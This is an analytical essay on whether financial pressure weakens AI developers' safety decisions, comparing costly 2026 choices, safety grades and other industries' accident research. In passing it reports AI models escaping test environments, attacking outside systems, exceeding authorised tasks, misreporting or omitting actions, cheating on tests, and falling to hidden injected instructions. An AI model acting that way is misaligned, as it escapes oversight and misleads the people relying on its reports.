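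Chen also cited speed, writing in the memo reported by WIRED that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. A separate review at the end is hard to fit into a monthly schedule. That argument is reasonable if the schedule is fixed, but it also means that OpenAI changed its safety organisation to suit the pace of releases. In the reported parts of the memo, Chen doesn't say whether that pace came from rivals, a need for revenue or faster technical progress.

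Separate safety teams have a poor record in some respects. The Next Web notes that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. Having such a team also did not guarantee safety, since OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while the Preparedness team still existed. Spreading out the specialists did not stop OpenAI from publishing unflattering test results in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that November.

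There is almost no independent evidence from AI companies, and the closest comes from ordinary software. In the 2016 State of DevOps survey, the best-performing organisations spent half as much time fixing security problems as the worst, and the researchers credited them with building security into daily work. But well-run companies may simply be better at both performance and security. Fixing routine flaws also differs from telling a chief executive that a finished product can't be released.

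Google's change doesn't fit the companies' usual argument that safety staff are more effective when they work close to developers. The company moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, where researchers build the models, and into global affairs, which deals with governments and public policy. By that argument, the move should have made the team less effective. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access, independence and the ability to spot threats.

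Where safety staff sit and whom they answer to are separate choices. Larkspur could place its testers in every product team and still have them report to a safety chief who sets their pay and can stop a launch. That would give it most of the advantages Chen describes without asking testers to overrule their own managers. A company that spreads out its safety staff and also gives product managers control over their careers has made a much bigger change, even if its announcement uses the same words. The most useful figures it could publish afterwards are how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one.

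## Safety decisions that cost the company money

In 2026 several developers held back a model, stopped training or refused a customer's terms, and said safety was the reason. A claim that financial pressure influences safety decisions is empty if no costly decision like these could count as evidence against it.

Giving up money for safety is evidence against financial pressure only if a company that needed money would have been less likely to do it, and sometimes the cautious choice is also the cheaper one.

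### When caution pays

Suppose Larkspur would lose $200 million of sales by delaying a model for six weeks. Launching now would add two percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost the company $15 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and lower valuation. The expected cost of launching now is $300 million, so Larkspur would wait even if its managers cared only about money. But if the company is worth $5 billion, its owners can't lose more than that. Their expected loss from launching now is at most $100 million, which is less than the $200 million lost by waiting, so they would launch.

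This calculation includes only harm that Larkspur pays for. A fault that drives away customers counts in full, while harm to strangers counts only if they sue or a regulator intervenes. Larkspur's caution about harm it would never have to pay for is therefore better evidence that its managers cared about something besides money.

A company may also delay a model because it needs money. If Larkspur shelves a risky model because a scandal would ruin its funding round, it has acted under financial pressure. So a costly delay counts against the claim that money made a company reckless, but it doesn't count against every financial motive.

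Four questions help to judge how costly a decision was:

1. How much money did the company expect to give up, compared with its revenue?
2. Could it easily reverse the decision?
3. Did rivals gain? If so, the decision also counts against racing.
4. Did someone force the company to do it?

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class made safe for general use. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of public sales. It has not published an estimate of what those sales would have been worth, but its revenue run rate rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May.

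Besides the publicity, Anthropic had a legal reason to restrict the model. If criminals had used it to break into a hospital, the victims might have sued and the government might have intervened. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve the public, in which case it lost little by selling to only 50 partners. The public release of Fable 5 makes a shortage less likely but doesn't rule it out, since Anthropic could have obtained more capacity by June.

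The government did intervene that month by restricting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone from 12 to 30 June. The shutdown probably cost Anthropic sales too, but it is weak evidence about the company's motives because the government forced it to act.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it stopped training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had repeatedly escaped their test environments and reached outside systems.

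OpenAI hasn't said what the pauses cost. Its compute commitments make idle chips expensive, but if capacity was scarce, it could have used the spare chips to serve customers, and a short pause might have cost little cash. Losing time against its rivals probably hurt OpenAI more, though it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite the August pause.

Fear of liability or regulation could explain both pauses. After one break-in, another would look much worse to a court or a regulator, so even a company that cared only about profit would have had a reason to pause.

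OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests, so its decision to shelve the model is harder to explain as a response to outside pressure. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and sometimes misreported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Mint explains that the model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

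The timing was bad for OpenAI. The news came out on 28 September, a day before its developer conference, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion, so an October launch would have suited it if it had wanted a new model to impress investors.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later than an October launch would have been. The company's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, or $109 million a day. If the better model would have raised revenue by 5% (an invented figure), the delay cost roughly $90 million to $260 million. A scandal that lowered OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation by 1% would have cost its shareholders $12.5 billion on paper, so protecting the valuation is a plausible reason for the delay.

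Product concerns explain OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra at least as well as safety concerns do. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did, so the model was a faulty product as well as a risky one. OpenAI may not have insisted on a complete repair, since its tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra also left things out when reporting on its work. The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI would not release just anything during a funding round, but only moderate evidence that it put safety before money.

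### OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026

In an interview on 11 September, Sam Altman ruled out an OpenAI IPO in 2026. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). This is a sensible safety reason, because public shareholders might punish a company that stopped training its best models.

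However, OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay before he gave that reason. Ma cites a June New York Times report that OpenAI might wait until 2027, and that a top consideration was the IPO of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told staff that the company would likely list in 2027, or earlier if the business kept improving, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*. Poor market conditions therefore explain the original plan to delay better than safety does, though safety may have made OpenAI more certain about it.

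Anthropic listed in November and raised about $79 billion, so investors were still willing to buy. They might have offered OpenAI less, because its reported operating losses were far larger than Anthropic's. By waiting, OpenAI also avoided publishing its accounts. It could still raise money privately and can list whenever it is ready, so the delay was a fairly small sacrifice.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

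Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best-documented costly decision of the year. The account below relies largely on the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic eventually agreed to all except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

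Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. It also thought Claude might collect far more information than intended during mass surveillance, and so break laws that protect civil liberties. It said giving up the two limits would undercut the company's "core identity".

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk. That label is meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the government had never applied it to an American company. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Dario Amodei publicly refused.

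The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a risk under two laws.

#### What OpenAI did

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon to replace Anthropic within hours of Hegseth's announcement, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. The deal caused dismay inside OpenAI. As the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were collapsing, Altman had told employees he was trying to "save" his competitor, according to internal messages seen by Axios and reported in *AI+ Government* (2026).

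OpenAI's deal could reflect both racing and a need for growth, since OpenAI gained a customer that its rival had just lost, but it could also reflect a sincere belief that the military needed a supplier. The deal reportedly lost OpenAI some users, who uninstalled ChatGPT in protest. By May the Pentagon had also agreed to use AI from Google, xAI and six other companies in its classified systems, but not from Anthropic.

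#### What the refusal might have cost

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its executives described the damage in court filings. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their main figures:

- Finance chief Krishna Rao said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Work for the Pentagon alone accounted for hundreds of millions.
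- Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector, expected to lose more than $150 million of annual recurring revenue from Pentagon contracts immediately.
- Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said the dispute had disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million. One customer had halved a $10 million contract.

Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win a court order, so its executives had a reason to emphasise the worst cases. The company's later growth suggests the damage was manageable. The Congressional Research Service also thought the financial effect might be small, because the government contracts were worth little compared with Anthropic's run rate.

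But Amodei had to decide in February, when he didn't know how fast revenue would grow. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7% of Anthropic's run rate at the time, so refusing would have been weak evidence if only the contract had been at stake. Hegseth's threats put much more revenue at risk. A loss of $3 billion, which is consistent with Rao's estimate, would have been about a fifth of the run rate. Amodei may have expected the courts to limit the damage, and the government's lawyer later conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

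The courts have given Anthropic only partial protection. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that one of the two designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a different court upheld the other designation. It found that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about Claude refusing to cooperate during an operation (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). That designation was still in force in mid-November, while Anthropic contested it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

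#### Other explanations for the refusal

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator on AI, accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity, but publicity is a poor explanation for a refusal that put so much business revenue at risk. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic could hardly have counted on Claude becoming the most popular free app in Apple's US store, as it did on 28 February.

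Fear of liability is more plausible, since a fatal mistake by an autonomous weapon could have badly damaged Anthropic. But such a mistake was hypothetical, while Hegseth's threat had a deadline. Many people harmed by mass surveillance would also never have learned of it or been able to sue.

Anthropic refused the terms partly for product reasons, since it doubted that Claude could do the work. A company desperate for revenue might have accepted them anyway and hoped that the military would be careful. The refusal is therefore good evidence that neither a need for money nor competition with rivals controlled the decision.

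One costly refusal is weak evidence about a company's other safety decisions, and this one doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with less money. The company had announced a $30 billion funding round two weeks earlier, so it could afford to lose customers. It had also given up its other restrictions during the talks, perhaps to keep the government's business. On the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development.

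The dispute may also have made caution more expensive for other developers. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a similar designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

### Comparing the decisions

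The table applies the four questions to each case. In one, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

| Decision | Money at stake | Easy to reverse? | Did rivals gain? | Forced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Possibly billions | Partly; lost customers might not return | Yes | No |
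| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Perhaps $90m to $260m | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | About two months of public sales | Yes | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI pauses training | Unknown | Yes | Possibly | No, but incidents left little choice |
| OpenAI rules out a 2026 listing | Little | Yes | Anthropic listed first | Partly, by the market |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No |
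| Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days of sales | No, until the government agreed | Possibly | Yes |

The Pentagon refusal is the strongest evidence against financial pressure, because Anthropic chose it, rivals gained from it and the expected loss was large. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the next strongest. It probably cost OpenAI 1% to 3% of a quarter's revenue, and OpenAI was selling a better version within two months.

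Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so the example helped his argument. Even if his account is accurate, Meta could wait several weeks for a new model without losing much income, because it earns nearly all its money from advertising. If a delay cost Meta $100 million, that would be less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, which it could afford whether or not it cared much about safety. The same loss would use up a third of the cash of a start-up with $300 million in the bank.

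## Comparing cash-rich and cash-constrained developers

If a shortage of money drives weak safety practice, rich developers should handle safety better than poor ones, and a poor developer should improve once it has raised money.

Observers can check the first prediction by comparing companies with each other, but the companies may also differ in age, customers and beliefs. They can check the second by comparing a company with its own past. Its founders and customers mostly stay the same, but rivals, laws and technology may change. Economists often combine the two comparisons in a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change at a company that received money, then subtract the change over the same period at one that didn't.

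Suppose Larkspur raises $10 billion, while its rival Tansy has had plenty of cash all along. The table shows how many weeks of safety tests each company runs on a major model (all figures are invented).

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Tansy | 9 | 11 | +2 |
| Difference in the changes | | | +1 |

Larkspur added three weeks of testing after raising money. Tansy added two weeks without raising any, perhaps because of a new law, so the best estimate of the money's effect is one week. This assumes that Larkspur would also have added two weeks without the money. The assumption fails if the law required more of Larkspur than of Tansy. It also fails if Tansy, worried about a richer rival, tested for less time than it otherwise would have, which would make the estimate too high.

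### Finances and safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broad independent measure of safety practice. Seven outside experts graded nine developers using evidence up to 3 June 2026, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The table lists these grades alongside financial figures, taken from company filings where possible. OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer, don't publish full accounts.

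| Developer | Financial position | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Profit of $26.2bn, but $9.1bn more cash out than in, third quarter of 2026 | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Profit of about $60bn in 2025 | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | Profit of about $102bn, year to June 2025 | Not graded |
| OpenAI | Reported adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn, third quarter of 2026 | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at 30 September 2026; operating loss of $567m in the third quarter; about $895bn of commitments | C+ (2.66) |
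| xAI (SpaceX) | The whole group raised $85.7bn in its June 2026 IPO | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | Raised €1.7bn in September 2025 | F (0.33) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Raised about $560m in its January 2026 IPO; loss of about $330m, first half of 2025 | D- (0.88) |
| MiniMax | Raised about $620m in its January 2026 IPO; adjusted loss of $186m, first nine months of 2025 | Not graded |

It isn't obvious which of these companies are cash-rich. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, or 121% of the cash its businesses generated. It covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. Rijo (2026) adds in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet listed $1.08 trillion of commitments in its filing.

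Those commitments equal about two years of Alphabet's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic's commitments equal about thirteen years of its revenue, although its cash equals nearly two years of revenue. An observer could therefore call Anthropic rich based on its cash or stretched based on its commitments. Its operating loss doesn't help much in deciding between the two. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that the quarter included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

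The result depends on how "cash-rich" is defined. Google, Meta and Alibaba Cloud (which the panel gave 0.87) all belong to large profitable companies, and their average score is 1.40. Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI and Mistral have relied on outside investors, and their average is almost the same, at 1.36. (DeepSeek, which scored 0.47, is in neither group because its finances are private.) If Anthropic moves to the rich group because of its cash, the averages become 1.7 and 1.0. Even that larger gap is weak evidence that wealth matters, because ten of the 70 ways to divide the eight companies into two groups of four would give the first group at least as big an advantage.

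Developers with more and less cash have also retreated from the same promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Google also published a model card late while it had plenty of cash.

Tests of the models themselves give a different ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026. One test measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another test hides malicious instructions in the material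 a model reads. Attackers succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3% of the time) and most often against a model from Nvidia, one of the most profitable companies in the world (94.3%).

Google's two results come from different models, one of them from its cheaper Flash line. Nvidia's model is open, meaning anyone can download and modify it, and open models generally did worse. Still, Google came first on one test and did very badly on the other. The same parent company paid for both models, so its wealth can't explain the difference.

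### Other differences between the companies

The index's grades track developers' ages more closely than their money. The panel failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023, and passed every older company. A young developer has had less time to hire safety staff and write policies. But Anthropic, founded in 2021, beat several much older companies, which suggests that its founders' concern about AI risk also matters. That concern could affect its finances too, if it attracts particular investors and customers.

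Customers and business models differ as well. Mistral told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes open models, so it can't withdraw one or add a filter after people have downloaded it. This is a reason to be careful before release, but it also means some safeguards reviewers look for at Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't work at Mistral.

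Regulation can raise a company's grade even if the company does little itself. The Future of Life Institute attributes Zhipu's result largely to Chinese rules, since the company has no published safety framework. The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and four of those five took the top four places. A company that does good work privately would score badly, and a developer with few staff may not have anyone available to complete the 35-question survey.

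A rich parent may still press its AI division for returns. Alphabet's shares fell about 11% after its third-quarter results because profits missed expectations and AI spending had pushed cash flow below zero, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. The shares fell even though cloud revenue had doubled in a year. Managers at Google DeepMind could reasonably conclude that they need to show more revenue soon, even though Alphabet can easily pay their salaries. No public evidence shows that this pressure has changed a safety decision there.

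The companies also own parts of each other. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reported in 2025 that gains on shareholdings, partly in Anthropic, had added $10.7 billion to Alphabet's quarterly profit, and that Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI. Anthropic has now committed about $121 billion to Google and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit. A setback at Anthropic would therefore hurt two of the rivals an observer might want to compare it with.

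### Did grades improve after developers raised money?

Four of the graded developers raised large sums between the index's December 2025 and July 2026 editions. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January. xAI raised $20 billion the same month and then became part of SpaceX. Anthropic announced a $30 billion round in February, and OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March.

None of the four developers that received money improved their grades. Anthropic stayed at C+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Zhipu from D to D-, and xAI from D to F. Among the developers that were already rich, Google and Alibaba kept their grades over the same period and Meta rose from D to D+. A difference-in-differences comparison therefore points the opposite way from the prediction.

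Some of these changes are tiny. The letter grades appear to round scores down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey, and it changed owners as well as receiving money. The new edition added one reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. These additions would cancel out in the comparison if they affected every company equally, but the military indicator matters more for companies that sell to armed forces.

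Better safety practice may also take longer than a few months to show. The grades show no sign of a benefit from money, but they don't rule one out.

### What economists learned about shortages of money

Economists have faced a similar problem when studying ordinary investment. A company that can borrow easily should build a factory whenever the factory is worth more than it costs, but one that can't borrow easily must wait for its own cash, so its investment should rise and fall with its cash flow.

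Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, looked for this pattern in 422 US manufacturers between 1970 and 1984. They grouped the companies by the share of profits paid as dividends, reasoning that a company that keeps nearly all its profits probably finds outside money expensive. After controlling for investment opportunities, measured by stock market value relative to assets, they found that an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents more investment in the lowest-dividend group and 23 cents in the highest. They took the difference as a sign of financial constraint.

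Safety testing that expands after good quarters and shrinks after bad ones may be a misleading sign that an AI developer is short of cash. The equivalent sign in corporate finance is investment that rises and falls with cash flow. In *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997), Kaplan and Zingales read the annual reports of the 49 companies in the lowest-dividend group. In 85% of the years they examined, the company could have invested more. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies that seemed least constrained.

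Cash flow can also reflect a company's prospects. When sales jump, a company has more cash and more reason to build a factory, so cash flow and investment rise together even if it could have borrowed the money. Similarly, a developer might expand its safety team after a good quarter because it has more users to protect. Fazzari and his co-authors later replied that the companies Kaplan and Zingales classed as constrained were so distressed that their spare cash went to creditors. If they were right, safety spending might follow cash flow at moderately constrained developers but not at the most distressed ones.

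Lamont (1997) avoided much of this problem in *Cash Flow and Investment* by using an outside shock, the fall in oil prices by about half in 1986, which left oil companies with much less cash. Lamont studied 40 businesses that these companies owned but that had little to do with oil, spread across 26 companies, and found that they cut investment compared with the typical company in their industries. Cheap oil hadn't made those businesses worse places to invest, so the parents' loss of cash was the likely cause. The cuts were concentrated in businesses that the rest of the company had been subsidising, so some of the lost investment may have been wasteful.

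An equivalent shock for AI would have to change a developer's cash without changing its rivals, its product or the dangers of its models. There are a few possibilities:

- **Rockets.** If regulators grounded SpaceX's rockets for six months after an accident, the group would lose launch revenue for reasons unrelated to AI. An observer could then compare xAI's safety staff and testing with those of other developers. This is the closest match to Lamont's design.
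- **Oil.** A new fall in oil prices would leave Gulf governments with less to invest. Developers that rely on their funds would lose a source of money, while others would be mostly unaffected.
- **Advertising.** Google and Meta earn most of their money from ads. A slump in advertising would reduce both companies' cash, though a recession severe enough to cause it would probably also reduce demand for AI.

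A fall in AI share prices is a much worse test. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that US share indexes hit seven-month lows on 19 November because investors worried about the outlook for AI. Such a fall makes it harder for developers to raise money, but it also changes what they expect to earn from a new model.

### Anthropic's listing as a test in progress

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and the company expected to receive about $79.4 billion of that. The Tech Portal reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Adding both sums to the cash Anthropic held in September gives about $237 billion, an increase of 80%. The months after the listing will test Dario Amodei's pledge, reported by Hindustan Times, that the company would not "bend to either business or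 political pressure".

The listing is a weak test of whether Anthropic had been short of cash because, as thezvi points out, the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had $131 billion of it. The listing is a better test of whether long-term bills were putting pressure on the company. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments are due before the end of 2030. Only $69.8 billion of this is due in the first year, so the bills then average about $116 billion a year, and the money from the listing would cover less than one of those later years.

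The table lists some things to compare. Its last column shows what an observer should expect if financial pressure had been weakening safety and the new money relieved that pressure.

| Measure | Before the listing | Expected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Days between Fable models | 84, then 69 | More |
| Safety's share of AI research computing | About 6% in one week in July | Higher |
| Safety framework | No general promise to pause alone | Firmer promises |
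| Safety index grade | C+ (2.66) | Higher, compared with Google and OpenAI |
| Cheating rate in Gray Swan's test | 4.1% for Fable 5.2 | Lower |

Amodei predicted that Anthropic's staff would need to spend even more of their effort checking that its systems are safe and secure. If the company published the number of people doing that work, anyone could see whether he was right.

Not every improvement after November would be due to the money. Anthropic said in its amended S-1 that it was already considering a change to its safety framework that would require human review of some research decisions. If it adopts the change in 2027, the idea will have predated the listing. Anthropic may also have improved its safety practices before investors examined them, so a baseline drawn only from the months since it submitted its draft S-1 in June could be unusually high. A fair comparison should include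 the months before June as well.

Competition and politics are changing too. Zvi's *AI #195* reports new models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Qwen in the week of the listing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, when Democrats also take control of both chambers of Congress. These changes affect several developers, so a comparison group would help control for them. Google and OpenAI are the obvious candidates, but neither is ideal, because Google owns part of Anthropic and OpenAI is raising money itself.

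A cash-rich developer may still face financial pressure from public shareholders. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and about 80% said they would cut spending such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety testing is a similar expense, since its cost appears this quarter and most of its benefit comes later, if at all. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that went public with companies that withdrew their planned listings after market falls. The patents of those that went public became less influential, and some of their best inventors left.

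Anthropic's founders control just over half the votes, but shareholders can still sell. The 11% fall in the share price of Alphabet, whose founders also control most of its votes, shows how quickly investors can react.

If the new cash and the new shareholders push in opposite directions, Anthropic's safety decisions might not change on average, even if each has an effect. Timing could help to separate the two effects. The cash is available all year, while shareholder pressure should be greatest just before quarterly results, after a sharp fall in the share price, and when insiders are about to sell. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, before they can sell all their shares, and the founders must wait up to a year. If Anthropic tests a model for an unusually short time before one of those dates, and no rival has just launched, shareholder pressure becomes a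 more plausible explanation.

OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which would provide a second case. If a change appeared at Anthropic after November 2026 and at OpenAI only after its own listing, it would be hard to attribute to a new law or a rival's model, which would probably have affected both companies at once.

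## Warning signs at cost-pressured firms in other industries

There are only a few frontier AI companies to compare. Airlines, factories and refineries have decades of company accounts and records of crashes and injuries, which researchers have used to test whether financial strain makes companies less safe. Inquiries into disasters can also show how much of the strain outsiders could have seen beforehand.

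### Does financial strain make companies less safe?

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared accident rates with profits at 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose used each airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) from the year before, so the cost of an accident couldn't have lowered the margin. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so better management alone is unlikely to explain why some airlines were both safer and more profitable.

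The average airline in the sample had 1.35 accidents a year, so a 7.4% difference is about one accident a decade, too small an effect to see at a single airline. The main estimate also just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or regulators watched them more closely.

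*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) covers 25,380 US workplaces owned by 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year. For an average workplace with 100 employees, that is about one extra injury every four years. Injuries in one year did not predict higher debt the next, which is some evidence that the injuries weren't causing the debt.

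Companies with more debt may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the credit crisis of 2007–08 and large swings in the oil price. Injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow moved the injury rate by between 8% and 12%. Each test has weaknesses. The companies that the credit crisis hit hardest already differed from the others, and the oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. But all three tests found the same pattern, even though the events affected different companies.

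Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found a similar pattern in product safety, which is closer to an AI developer's situation than staff injuries are. Companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with a lot of debt falling due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls. But recalls are partly a company's own choice, so if companies short of cash put them off, recall figures understate the effect on product safety.

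But several early studies of airlines, including one by Devra Golbe in 1986, found little correlation between finances and accidents. Rose thought their samples were too small to detect one. In 2003 Randall Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw note that this sample was small too, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule.

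*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that pressure from lenders to cut costs makes workplaces more dangerous. Lenders often gain the power to apply this pressure when a company breaks the terms of a loan. However, *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries at US metal mines rose substantially when metal prices rose. When prices are high, a mine loses more money by stopping production for safety. Events that only gave mines more cash lowered injury rates. An AI developer with booming sales may therefore have a stronger reason to avoid a delay than one with flat sales, even though it has more money.

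Financial targets may also matter as much as how much money a company has. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Peter Madsen on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Similarly, The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found higher injury rates at companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that beat them easily or missed them.

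These two results suggest that managers cut corners when doing so could make the difference between hitting and missing a target. They don't fit a simple rule that poorer companies are less safe. At Anthropic, the quarters to examine would therefore include those in which it narrowly beats analysts' forecasts as well as those in which it falls short.

Financial strain seems to make companies less safe, but most of the measured effects are around 5% to 10%. Ohlrogge found a much larger effect, a 50% rise in water pollution, but in companies close to bankruptcy.

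### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

Outsiders already had good reason to think the refinery was dangerous. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) counted 23 earlier deaths there in 30 years. But OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had collected only $77,860 in fines from the refinery over two decades, so the fines alone would have made its problems look minor. OSHA had also made just one planned inspection of the refinery's controls against major accidents, in 1998.

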